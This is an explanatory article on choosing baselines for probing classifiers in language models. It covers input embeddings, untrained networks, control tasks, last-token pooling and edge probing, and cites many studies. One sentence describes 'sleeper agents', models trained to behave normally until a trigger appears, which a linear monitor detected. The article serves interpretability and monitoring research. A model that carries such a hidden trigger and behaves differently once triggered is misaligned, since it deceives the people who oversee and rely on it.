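# Baselines for probing neural networks: untrained networks, input embeddings and conditional probing

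## What a probe measures and what its accuracy leaves open

Probing tests what information a neural network carries internally. A researcher chooses a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, and trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict that property from the numbers the network computes while processing the input. If the probe predicts well on examples it did not see in training, those numbers carry the property in a form the probe can use. High accuracy does not by itself show that the network learned the property, and much of the criticism of probing concerns that inference.

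Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the idea to image classifiers. They attached a linear classifier to every layer of a network, called these classifiers probes, and compared them to thermometers measuring temperature in many places at once. They also kept the probes' training from altering the network, because a measuring instrument should not change what it measures. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) still credits linear probes to them.

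### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network has a table with one vector (a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers) for each token, and it starts by looking up the vector for each token in the text. This vector is the input embedding, or layer 0, and it does not depend on the neighbouring tokens. Some models add a second vector that marks the token's position, but "blind" at a given position still starts with the same vector in every sentence.

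The layers come next. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result, with normalisation left out, as

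$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{attention output}_k + \text{MLP output}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ stands for the input embeddings and $h_\ell$ for the vectors after layer $\ell$. From layer 1 onwards a token's vector can depend on the other tokens, which makes it a contextual representation. The formula also has a consequence that matters throughout this subject: the input embedding remains a term in the sum at every depth. Later layers may cancel it or bury it, but it does not disappear merely because more layers follow.

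Activations are the numbers a network computes for a given input, and a representation is the vector of activations for one token or text at one layer. Researchers call activations frozen when they keep a finished network's weights fixed, store the vectors it produces and train only the probe on them.

### A probing experiment, step by step

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) uses the example sentences "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". "Blind" is an adjective in the first and a verb in the second. Its input embedding (layer 0) is the same in both, so a part-of-speech probe on that layer has to give both the same tag and gets at least one wrong. A probe on a later layer can get both right if the vector for "blind" contains some information about "is" and "can".

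Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, ran this experiment on RoBERTa-base, a language model with an embedding layer and twelve contextual layers. Their procedure is typical:

1. Collect activations. They ran English sentences from the OntoNotes corpus through the network and took the vector for each word at layer 0 and at each of the twelve layers above. Where RoBERTa splits a word into several tokens, they averaged the vectors of the pieces.
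2. Attach labels. Each word comes with one of 17 coarse tags, such as noun, verb or adjective.
3. Train the probe, separately for each layer. Theirs computes $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$: the matrix $W$ turns the vector $h$ into one score per tag, $b$ shifts the scores, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to raise the probability of the correct tags. Since a RoBERTa-base vector has 768 numbers, this probe has 13,073 adjustable parameters, a tiny fraction of what the network has.
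4. Test on held-out data. They scored the probe on sentences it had not seen in training, because a probe can do well on its own training examples just by memorising them.

The result is a score for each layer, which is hard to interpret alone. Belinkov asks whether a score of 87.8 in a hypothetical experiment is high or low. A flat curve across layers is also hard to interpret. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) classifies words using features extracted from a current model's activations, and its scores stay roughly steady across layers, with a slight dip in the last few. That pattern would appear if every layer did important grammatical work, but also if the input embeddings already encoded the tags and later layers only preserved that information.

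The score also depends on the kind of probe. A linear probe like the one above can only take weighted sums of the numbers in the vector. An MLP probe can combine them in more complicated ways and will often score higher on the same activations. Here, a property is accessible when a probe of a stated kind can predict it from the representation. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in a short review of the method that a linear probe's failure means only that the property is not linearly readable at that point in the network, which is weak evidence that it is absent.

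### Why a layer cannot add information

The layers of an image classifier cannot add information about what a picture shows, by a theorem called the data processing inequality, but a probe's error can still fall from layer to layer. When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, the error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block they measured, with only one slight reversal.

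Let $S$ be a sentence, $T$ the tag of the word at some position in it, and $R$ the full set of vectors that a layer produces for the sentence. The mutual information between tag and representation is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before anyone looks at $R$, and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains afterwards for an ideal guesser with unlimited computing power. In a frozen network the same sentence always yields the same vectors, so $R$ is a deterministic function of $S$. The inequality then states that

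$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S).$$

Anyone who has the sentence $S$ can run the network to obtain $R$, so they can make any guess that someone could make from $R$. The converse can fail. If the network maps two sentences to the same vectors, nobody can tell from $R$ which sentence it was given. Likewise, each layer either keeps all the information that reaches it or loses some of it.

This also applies to what the network learned in training. Suppose a probe predicts a city's latitude from a model's vector for the city's name. The model's weights may well reflect a lot of geography, but they are the same for every input, and the name already determines the latitude. So training can only have changed how the vector encodes the latitude.

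The theorem compares the whole sentence with the whole layer. It does not apply to a single word, whose vector in a later layer can hold more information, in the strict sense, than its input embedding. For example, the contextual vector for "blind" may hold information about "can" that attention moved there from another position. Pimentel and colleagues point out that with perfect probes this surplus would equal $I(T;S \mid W)$, the amount the sentence $S$ reveals about the tag $T$ once one knows the word $W$. That quantity is a property of English, so it would be the same for any network that loses no information.

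Networks usually seem to lose no information about their input. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT, the model they studied, never gives two words in context exactly the same vector, which implies that its vectors hold as much information about syntax as the sentence does. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later proved a similar result for decoder-only transformers, in which each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. With probability one over the random starting weights, different prompts give different vectors at the last token, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. They also compared the vectors for 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike. The proof assumes smooth components and does not cover BERT or RoBERTa. Where it does apply, mutual information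 is the same for an untrained network, a trained one and the raw text, so it cannot distinguish between them.

So probing can tell us about a network only if it measures how easily information can be used, rather than how much there is. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of an encrypted document, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text but is less useful because decrypting it takes an enormous amount of work. A network's layers can likewise make information easier to use. If a layer moves the vectors for verbs to one side of a plane and everything else to the other, a linear probe can identify verbs perfectly, though the layer has added no information. Alain and Bengio resolved their own puzzle this way, explaining that the deeper layers of a classifier hold less information than the pixels but present it in a more convenient form.

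Pimentel and colleagues treat mutual information as the natural quantity for a probe to estimate. On that view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, and there is no difference between a probe that finds linguistic structure and one that learns the task. They grant that other researchers may want to measure how easily information can be extracted, but object that nobody had defined this rigorously. Hewitt and colleagues conclude instead that mutual information was never the goal, and they build on V-information, which counts only the information that a specified family of predictors can use. The second position is more useful for anyone who wants to know what a layer does. However, how easily information can be extracted depends on the predictor, so any claim about it has to specify the probe.

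### Four claims behind one number

Suppose a linear probe on layer 8 tags 95% of held-out words correctly. A paper might take this as support for any of the following:

1. Part of speech is accessible at layer 8.
2. It is more accessible there than in the input.
3. Training put it there.
4. The network uses it.

Belinkov complains that studies have described good scores in terms of "quality", "readability" or "usability", often without defining these words. Such loose terms make it easy to move from the first item on the list to the last.

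The score is direct evidence that the information is accessible, and for some purposes that is enough. Barez and colleagues discuss a linear detector for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random triggered input above a random ordinary one) of over 99%. A monitor like this needs a reliable signal, and the signal's origin matters little.

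To claim that layer 8 improves on the input, one also has to probe the input, usually the input embeddings. To claim that training is responsible, one has to probe an untrained network of the same architecture. Neither baseline replaces the other. Input embeddings are themselves trained, so training may have encoded part of speech in layer 0 and left the later layers nothing to improve. Layer 8 may also beat the input embeddings by mixing its inputs in a way that random weights would have done just as well.

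No baseline shows that the network uses the property. Testing that requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. In amnesic probing, researchers repeatedly train a linear probe and remove the directions it relies on from the activations, then measure how far the model's performance drops. Belinkov reports that removing properties with high probe accuracy did not always cause a large drop. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that separates true from false statements in the activations of Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the probe's direction into smaller features. Deleting features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the outputs. Deleting the same number of features flipped 6% when they mattered only to the probe and 1% when they were chosen at random.

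A network can also depend on vectors from which a probe recovers little. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at the objects' positions with those from another image changes the model's answer, although probes recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, a probe predicts the count accurately from the vectors at those positions, but replacing them no longer affects the answer.

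### Three rival explanations

Even when nobody claims that the network uses the property, a probe's high score can be explained without the layer under study, without training, or without the network at all.

A probe may be able to predict a label from the word alone. "The" is a determiner wherever it occurs, so a probe that can identify the word can answer with its usual tag. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) warns that a probe can score well by memorising word identities. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that linear probes recover the token with high accuracy from the earliest layers of current models. A score achieved this way is real, but it is not evidence that the contextual layers contributed to it.

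The architecture may also mix the words usefully without any training. Attention with random weights still blends each token's vector with those of other tokens, the running total still carries the input embedding upwards, and random non-linear functions give a linear probe new combinations of the input. Alain and Bengio had noticed that the untrained layers of a digit classifier helped their probes. If this accounts for the score, the layer does make the property more accessible, but not because of training.

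Finally, the probe may have learned the task itself, since it is trained on labelled examples. If almost every vector identifies the text it came from, a large enough probe with enough data could learn the tags from scratch. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) treats this as a confounding factor that grows with the size of the probe. The usual check is the control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. Researchers give each word type an arbitrary label, train the same kind of probe to predict it, and subtract the accuracy on this control task from the accuracy on the real one. Hewitt and Liang named the difference selectivity. According to Belinkov, linear probes tend to have high selectivity and non-linear probes low selectivity, and it is unclear how to extend the check from words to whole sentences.

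High selectivity does not rule out the other two explanations. Trained input embeddings may place nouns near other nouns, so a linear probe on layer 0 could correctly tag even words missing from its training data. Such a probe would do well on real labels and fail on arbitrary ones, so its selectivity would be high even though it used no contextual layer.

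## Choosing the baseline that could defeat the claim

A comparison supports a claim only if its result could have contradicted the claim. A probing study therefore starts before anyone collects activations. The researchers state the claim in one sentence, identify a rival explanation that would make it false even though the probe scores well, and choose a baseline that works the way that explanation describes.

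A claim about a probe has to state what the probe's score should exceed. Almost any result fits "Layer 11 encodes emotion" because it gives no such comparison. A more testable claim is "By layer 11 the network has combined the words of a text so that its emotion is easier to read than from the words alone." The rival explanation is that the words alone reveal the emotion, and a classifier that only counts words is a suitable baseline because it has no other information to use.

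Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, ran this comparison on the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They gave it short descriptions of situations, each labelled with one of ten emotions, and averaged each layer's vectors over the text. A linear probe on layer 11 identified the right emotion for 63.6% of held-out texts. A classifier on TF-IDF features (word counts that give more weight to rarer words) reached 54.6%, and a probe on the input embeddings reached 54.5%. Guessing would get 10%. The claim still holds, but the margin is 9 points over these baselines, compared with 54 over guessing. The two baselines probably agree because averaging input embeddings ignores word order, just as counting words does.

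### Why beating chance is too weak

A majority-class baseline always predicts the most common label. Beating it shows only that the vectors carry some information about the label, which is expected because the network computed them from text related to the label. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) probes for a question's level in Bloom's taxonomy, a six-step ranking of how much thinking a question demands. Chance accuracy is 16.7%, while a TF-IDF classifier, which uses only weighted word counts from the question, reaches 73%. A probe with 70% accuracy would be far above chance but still worse than the TF-IDF classifier.

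Some studies replace the vectors with random numbers, which may not be a stricter test. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) generates random vectors with the same size and variance as BERT's and keeps the real labels. If every occurrence of a word gets new random numbers, the probe can learn only how common each label is, as *Probing with Noise* (2022) explains, so this baseline is equivalent to the majority-class baseline but takes more computation. Giving each word type one fixed random vector creates a harder baseline to beat, because the probe can then memorise each word's usual label.

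*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares sentiment probes on every layer of BERT with the same probes on 100 copies of BERT that have random weights. Every trained layer beat guessing by a wide margin, so a study that compared only with chance would have reported success at every layer. But a significance test could not distinguish any trained layer from the random copies. For part-of-speech tags, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The sentiment result does not prove that training added nothing, because with 1,000 sentences the test could miss a modest advantage, and the later layers did have a larger lead over the random copies.

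### The candidates

The table lists the usual baselines, roughly from weakest to strongest. An untrained network has random weights throughout. In the table, a partly randomised network keeps its trained input embeddings but has random weights above them. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved partway through training. Every comparison should use the same texts, labels and kind of probe.

| Baseline | What it holds fixed | What it removes | Claim that survives if the representation beats it |
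|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class | How common each label is | The input | The vectors have some relation to the property |
| Most frequent label for each word | Which word it is | Similarity between words, and context | The probe does more than recall each word's usual label |
| Surface features and word counts | Words, length, position or short phrases, as chosen | Learned word meaning and most of the sentence's structure | These features do not account for the score |
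| Input embeddings | Trained word vectors | All mixing with other tokens | The layers add something to the single word |
| Untrained network | Architecture and text | Everything learned, including word meaning | Training helped somewhere, perhaps only in the input embeddings |
| Partly randomised network | Architecture, text and trained input embeddings | Whatever the later layers learned | Training the later layers helped |
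| Partly trained checkpoint | Architecture and training up to that step | Later training | The property became more accessible after that step |
| Previous layer | The trained network below the layer | The layer itself | This layer makes the property more accessible |

Beating a baseline rules out one alternative explanation for a probe's accuracy and leaves the others open. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) argue in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* that no baseline can establish that a representation contains linguistic structure, because nobody knows all the other ways in which the representation differs from the baseline. That seems right, and it means baselines are better at defeating claims than at proving them. For example, if a probe scores as well on the input embeddings as on layer 8, the claim that layer 8 makes the property more accessible to that probe loses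 its support, whatever else the vectors contain.

### No baseline is strongest for every claim

Word counts are a strong baseline for some properties and a weak one for others. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier detects toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model past its restrictions) with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98. For sentiment it reaches only 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a probe. The paper attributes this gap to phrases like "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine.

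A probe can also beat a baseline on some labels within a task but not on others, which a single average would hide. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) classifies the operations in a model's written-out reasoning, and its probes beat the text classifiers overall in all three models. For decomposition, however, the text classifier did slightly better because of stock expressions. Bollepally and colleagues found that the probe separated furious from grateful texts 98.0% of the time, against 87.5% for TF-IDF, but did no better than TF-IDF at separating afraid from terrified (60.3% against 61.4%).

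The strongest network baseline also depends on the property being probed. An untrained network with random embeddings has no information about word meaning, so its starting vectors for "city" and "town" are no more alike than those for "city" and "spoon". Trained input embeddings capture that similarity but lack context, which an untrained network can supply. An untrained network may therefore beat the input embeddings on a property that depends on neighbouring words and lose on one that depends on what the words mean.

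A partly randomised network combines input embeddings with random layers, but it is not always a stronger baseline than the embeddings alone. In *What Do You Learn from Context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) took ELMo, a language model with recurrent layers, and replaced all the weights above its word layer with random matrices. This network beat the word layer alone, and the learned weights accounted for just over 70% of the full network's advantage. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports the opposite order. When probes predicted the coordinates of places from the small language model Pythia-160m, they explained about 45% of the variance from the input embeddings and about 38% after randomised layers, so running only the randomised network would have tested the claim against the weaker baseline.

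How a baseline compares also depends on the amount of training data. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to label the grammatical relation between two words. Probes on BERT's input embeddings did better than probes on its sixth layer with up to 1,024 training examples, but worse with 4,096.

Text classifiers are also limited as baselines because the text determines the vectors. A good enough text classifier could always match the probe, so beating a particular one shows only that it was too weak. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of "model-internal information" only if it beats both the majority class and a classifier trained on the prompt's text. This is a sensible minimum, but "model-internal information" is too strong a description of what passing it shows.

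Choosing test items that the rival baseline gets wrong often helps more. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probes for the capabilities a query requires, and includes 220 queries with misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B got 79% of the targeted labels right, while a classifier on short word sequences and another on sentence embeddings each got about 62%.

### Changing the labels is a different test

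Every baseline in the table keeps the true labels and changes the probe's input, whereas label controls keep the network's vectors as the input and change the labels.

The simplest check is to shuffle the training labels. When Bollepally and colleagues did this, accuracy fell to 10.6%, so their fitting procedure does not produce high scores by itself. The other common check is a control task, which assigns an arbitrary label to each word type. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses one for its part-of-speech probes. Neither check can show that a layer or its training contributed anything, because the vectors still come from the same layer of the same trained network.

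The names do not always follow this division. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* calls its random-vector baseline a "control probe", although the baseline keeps the labels. Belinkov lists two more controls that do not change the probe's labels. Control functions, from Pimentel and colleagues, transform the vectors, so they belong with the representation baselines. Control datasets change the network's training data so that the property has the same value in every example. Probes could sometimes predict the property from a network trained this way, even though the property was of no use for the network's task.

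### A worked example: is the noun a subject?

One example is the claim that layer 8 of the twelve-layer BERT-base encodes whether a noun is a subject. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) tested nearly this claim in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*. They collected 864 nouns that were subjects and 864 that were objects, and trained a small non-linear probe on each layer to tell them apart. Such a dataset should exclude pronouns and passive sentences, as *Deep Subjecthood* (2021), an earlier study of multilingual BERT, does. English pronouns can reveal the answer by their form ("she" against "her"). The subject of a passive sentence is the thing acted upon, so including passives would confuse being a subject with being the one who acts.

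With two classes of equal size, the majority baseline scores 50%. Predicting each word's most frequent label does little better if most test nouns are missing from the training data, so both baselines are easy to beat. Word counts for the whole sentence can't distinguish its subject from its object, because they are the same for both.

The input embeddings are a much harder baseline to beat. Nouns for people and animals tend to be subjects, so a probe can often tell that "chef" is the subject and "onion" the object without seeing the sentence. For this reason, Papadimitriou and colleagues found high average accuracy at every layer, which hid what the layers contributed. They therefore separated the nouns that a probe on the input embeddings classified correctly from those it got wrong. On the second group, the probes became accurate only after BERT's middle layers. This result needs careful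 interpretation because the embedding baseline scores zero on that group by construction, so even random guessing would beat it.

The second test avoids the problem by swapping subject and object, turning sentences like "The chef chopped the onion" into "The onion chopped the chef". An embedding baseline has to give "onion" the same answer both times, so it is right for exactly one sentence in each pair. Probes on BERT's higher layers classified both versions with high accuracy, so this baseline does not defeat the claim that those layers reflect more than the words themselves.

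A probe could also rely on word position, since English subjects usually come early. The researchers shuffled words locally, moving none by more than two places, and trained and tested new probes on the shuffled sentences. These probes were close to chance on nouns whose meaning suggested the wrong role, so rough position alone is not enough to identify the role.

A probe that identifies subjects from BERT's vectors might be relying on neighbouring words. Kunz and Kuhlmann could predict the next word from a token's layer-3 BERT vector 62% of the time. If the vector for "onion" can be used to predict that "chopped" comes next, the probe can learn by itself that a noun followed by a verb is usually a subject. The right baseline is therefore a probe that is given the word-layer vectors of a word and the two words on each side of it. Tenney and colleagues built this baseline for ELMo, and it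 captured 80–90% of ELMo's performance on several syntactic tasks, including labelling grammatical relations such as subject.

If the claim is about layer 8 in particular, the baseline should be layer 7. BERT acquires this information gradually over the first half of the network, so layer 7 will probably do about as well, and "by layer 8" would be more accurate. Even a clear rise from one layer to the next can be misleading. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* finds that how easily a token's identity can be read does not change steadily with depth. A property that the word mostly predicts could therefore become more accessible only because the word's identity did. Swapped sentences also guard against this.

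These comparisons don't show that BERT learned to mark subjects in training, because random layers also mix information about position and neighbouring words into each vector. The two versions of "onion" would therefore differ in a randomised network too. To show that training the layers produced the ability, a probe has to score higher on the trained network than on the partly randomised one, preferably on the swapped sentences. A partly trained checkpoint would help only with a claim about when the ability appeared.

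## Building a baseline from the input embeddings

An input-embedding baseline is a second probe, trained on layer 0 instead of the deeper layer. Several small choices in building it can give one probe an advantage that doesn't come from the layers in between.

### Which vectors to use

The default baseline is the model's own input embeddings (layer 0). They take almost no extra computation, because the run that produces the deeper activations also produces them. The alternative is static vectors from another source, such as GloVe or fastText, which give each word one fixed vector learned from a large text collection. Static vectors are suitable for testing the claim that a contextual model represents something better than ordinary word vectors do.

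Separately trained word vectors such as GloVe are a less suitable baseline for claims about the model's layers, because they differ from layer 0 in training text, vector size and treatment of rare words. Tenney and colleagues found that the word-level vectors inside ELMo scored 5.4 points higher than GloVe on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. If a study had used GloVe as the baseline for the full ELMo, its estimate of the gain from context would have included those points.

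Layer 0 includes position in only some models. BERT and GPT-2 add a position vector to each token's embedding, and common software returns the sum as layer 0. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models handle position inside attention, so their layer 0 holds only the token's embedding. A probe on single words could use the position vector to guess which nouns are subjects. Running the baseline with and without position vectors shows how much of its score comes from the word.

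### Pieces of words and whole texts

Labels usually belong to words, but models split words into tokens in different ways. Tenney and colleagues wrote a procedure to match each labelled span to the corresponding tokens of each model. When a word has several tokens, the probe needs one vector for all of them, and averaging is the safest choice. If a model splits "blindness" into "blind" and "ness" and researchers keep only the last token, the baseline loses "blind", because the layer 0 vector for "ness" contains nothing about the other token. At deeper layers, attention may have moved information about "blind" into that vector.

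For a property of a whole text, such as its sentiment, the simplest baseline averages the embeddings $e(t_i)$ of its $n$ tokens:

$$\bar{h}_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(t_i).$$

Alexis Conneau and colleagues also used averaged fastText vectors as a baseline when they probed sentence encoders in 2018. Averaging discards word order, and adding position vectors does little to restore it, because the average of the position vectors depends only on the number of tokens. A probe could, however, use that average to detect the text's length.

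### The same probe, data and tuning

Both probes need the same architecture, training examples and test examples. The amount of training data alone can change the results. In the emotion study by Bollepally and colleagues, the layer-11 probe lost about 5 points, more than half of its lead over the input embeddings, when it was trained on 80 texts per emotion instead of 320. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports a similar effect for a TF-IDF classifier of toxic text, which has an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000.

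Related texts should stay on the same side of the split. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* labels steps in a model's reasoning and keeps all the steps for one question together, both for the probes and for the text classifiers. Otherwise a classifier could do well by recognising the question.

The probe on each layer also needs its own tuning. Most probes use regularisation, a penalty on large weights that limits overfitting. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, found that the typical size of the activations in OLMo-2 1B, a small language model, grew from about 0.13 in the early layers to about 1.0 in the late ones. A probe needs larger weights to get the same effect from smaller activations, so the same penalty restricts probes on early layers more. Rescaling every layer's vectors to a common size and choosing each layer's penalty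 by cross-validation on the training data removes this disadvantage.

Studies also tend to compare the best of many layers with a single baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* defines what the activations add as the probe's peak accuracy minus the strongest baseline's accuracy. If researchers use the test data to find the peak, the probe has as many chances to score well as there are layers, so part of its lead may be luck. They can avoid this by choosing the layer on separate data or fixing it in advance.

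### Word counts as companions

Pooled embeddings and word counts have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to run both. Averaging embeddings blurs individual words, especially in long texts, whereas a word-count classifier can give each word its own weight. But a word-count classifier learns nothing about words missing from its training texts, while a probe on embeddings can treat them like words with similar embeddings. Counting n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive words or characters, captures a little word order. For example, a classifier that counts word pairs can learn a weight for "not good", which a probe on averaged single-word embeddings cannot.

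The settings in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* are a reasonable starting point. One classifier is a logistic regression on counts of single words and word pairs, excluding those that occur in only one text or in more than 95% of texts. A separate classifier uses only surface features such as length, capital letters, digits and whether the question mentions a year.

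A simple text baseline can beat a more elaborate one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, a classifier on sentence embeddings (vectors from a separate model that encodes whole sentences) scored 11 points lower than the TF-IDF baseline. Running several baselines and comparing the probe with the best one is therefore safest.

Word counts sometimes predict a label better than a model's activations do. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) probes 22 models for how strong the evidence behind a medical claim is. A TF-IDF classifier, which uses weighted word counts, scored 78.9, higher than the probes on the models' activations. Adding the activations to the word counts helped in none of the 22 models and lowered the score by 5.6 points on average. The score fell because the classifier had to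 fit many extra features to limited data. The activations didn't remove any information, since an ideal classifier would have ignored them.

### The last-token error

The most common error with this baseline occurs when a probe reads only one token to predict a property of a whole text. Researchers often choose the last token because, in a decoder-only model, only its representation can depend on the entire text. They then plot the probe's accuracy at that position for every layer, starting from layer 0.

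At layer 0, the last token's vector reflects only that token. If every prompt ends with "Answer:", or every text ends with a full stop, all the examples have the same vector at layer 0. The probe can then only predict the most common label, so the curve starts at chance whatever the property is.

When a probe reads only the last position, its accuracy can rise from the input embeddings to a deeper layer even if the network doesn't work out the property. For example, if the property is whether the text contains the word "cat", attention only has to copy some trace of that word to the last position. A fair baseline pools the embeddings of the whole text, so that its probe has the same words to work with. That probe might detect "cat" just as well as a probe on the deeper layer.

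A single-position baseline still supports a narrow claim. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trains probes to predict how many more tokens Qwen3-4B will write as it solves school maths problems. The probe at layer 0 does much worse than a probe on all layers together, and the paper correctly concludes that the signal does not come from the current token in isolation. But the wording of the question or the number of tokens already written might also predict the length of the answer. Testing those explanations would require baselines that use pooled embeddings of the text so far and a simple token count.

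Pooling the deeper layer as well as the input embeddings makes depth the only difference between the probes. How much pooling changes the deeper layer's score depends on the task. *Grounding Probes* (2026) has one model read another model's response and probes the reader's activations to detect made-up content in the response. Averaging activations over the response beat using a single position in all 28 combinations of layer and model. At the selected layers, probes on the averages scored between 0.733 and 0.803, where 0.5 is chance. Probes on the second-to-last token of the response scored at most 0.703, and probes on the last token of the prompt, which comes before the response, scored about 0.52.

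For sentiment, by contrast, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that averaging over tokens raised the AUROC by only 0.006 to 0.015 compared with using the last token, and none of the differences was significant. Reporting the deeper layer with both averaging and the last token is useful because if a last-token probe scores lower than pooled embeddings, the cause may be the token position rather than the layer.

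### Edge probing: what context adds to the word

Tenney and colleagues built their 2019 study around the comparison with layer 0. Their method, edge probing, puts different kinds of annotation into one format, in which the probe receives one or two spans of text and predicts a label for them. In "Mary pushed John", for example, it receives "pushed" and "Mary" and should label Mary as the one who pushes. The probe combines the vectors inside each span and passes the result to a small non-linear network. It has no access to vectors outside the spans, so any information it uses from the rest of the sentence has to come through the contextual vectors inside them.

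For the baseline, they trained the same probe on each model's word-level vectors. The table gives their results for ELMo in F1, a score out of 100 that both missed and wrong labels lower. The last column, calculated from their scores, shows what share of the gap between the baseline and 100 the full model closed.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Layer 0 | Full ELMo | Gain | Distance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
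| Part of speech | Noun, verb and so on | 90.4 | 96.7 | 6.3 | 66% |
| Constituents | Type of phrase | 69.1 | 84.6 | 15.4 | 50% |
| Dependencies | Grammatical relation between two words | 80.4 | 93.9 | 13.6 | 69% |
| Named entities | Person, organisation and so on | 92.0 | 95.6 | 3.5 | 44% |
| Semantic roles | Who did what to whom | 74.1 | 90.1 | 16.0 | 62% |
| Coreference (OntoNotes) | Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 75.3 | 84.0 | 8.7 | 35% |
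| Proto-roles (first dataset) | Attributes such as awareness | 80.1 | 84.8 | 4.7 | 24% |
| Proto-roles (second dataset) | Attributes such as awareness | 82.1 | 83.1 | 1.0 | 6% |
| Coreference (Winograd) | What an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 54.3 | 53.5 | −0.8 | none |
| Relations | For example, cause and effect | 55.7 | 77.8 | 22.1 | 50% |

Tenney and colleagues concluded that context mainly improves syntax and adds comparatively little to semantics. The gains on constituents and dependencies fit this conclusion, as do the small gains on proto-roles. The pattern also appears within semantic roles. Core roles, such as who acts and who is acted upon, depend closely on syntax and gained 19.0 points, while other roles, such as purpose and cause, gained 8.8.

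The size of a gain depends partly on how far the baseline is from a perfect score. Context improved part-of-speech scores by less than half as many points as dependency scores, but it closed about the same share of the gap in both. The Winograd result is weak evidence either way, because its margin of error was about 3 points.

The contrast between syntax and semantics was weaker in BERT-large, a later and larger model. Its gain on OntoNotes coreference was no longer small. The score rose from 75.7 at layer 0 to 91.4, about as much as the score for dependencies (80.2 to 95.4). But the score for proto-roles in the second dataset, another semantic task, still rose by only 2.5 points.

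The choice of baseline explains most of the gain on relations, which is the largest of any task and seems to contradict the overall conclusion because relations are a semantic task. In "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure", a layer-0 probe receives only "burst" and "pressure", so it has no access to "caused", the word between them that indicates the relation. When Tenney and colleagues gave the baseline a list of the words in the sentence, it recovered more than 70% of ELMo's advantage. The original comparison is a milder form of the last-token error, because the deeper vectors could draw on words that the baseline never received.

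Much of full ELMo's remaining advantage over layer 0 came from nearby words. A baseline with the embeddings of the word and one neighbour on each side closed 72% of the gap, averaged over the tasks, and two neighbours on each side closed 79%. For constituents, the wider window matched full ELMo. On dependencies, full ELMo scored only 7 points lower for words eight tokens apart than for adjacent words, while the window baselines' scores dropped quickly with distance. The evidence that ELMo's layers carry information about sentence structure therefore comes mainly from words that are far apart.

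Full ELMo combined all its layers, including layer 0, using weights learned for each task, so the scores do not show which layer produced these gains.

### Authorship probes against four text baselines

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used pooled embeddings as a baseline in testing whether language models' activations distinguish German texts written by people from those written by AI. It covered six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants. The probes read the last position of the prompt, from which the model generates its answer. In the plain prompt, that position always holds the end of "Antwort:" ("Answer:"), so a layer-0 probe there would have scored at chance.

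Laubrock instead averaged the input embeddings of the text. The other three baselines were classifiers trained on runs of two to four characters, on single words and word pairs, and on 14 surface statistics such as sentence length and punctuation. All four baselines used the same cross-validation scheme as the probes, which kept each human text together with the AI texts derived from it so that a classifier could not benefit from recognising a topic. To compare models, Laubrock used probes at a fixed depth, two thirds of the way through the network, to avoid picking the best layer afterwards.

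The hardest texts were 300 chat messages, each cut to 25 words. Laubrock measured how well a classifier separated the two groups with

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\, z(\text{AUROC}),$$

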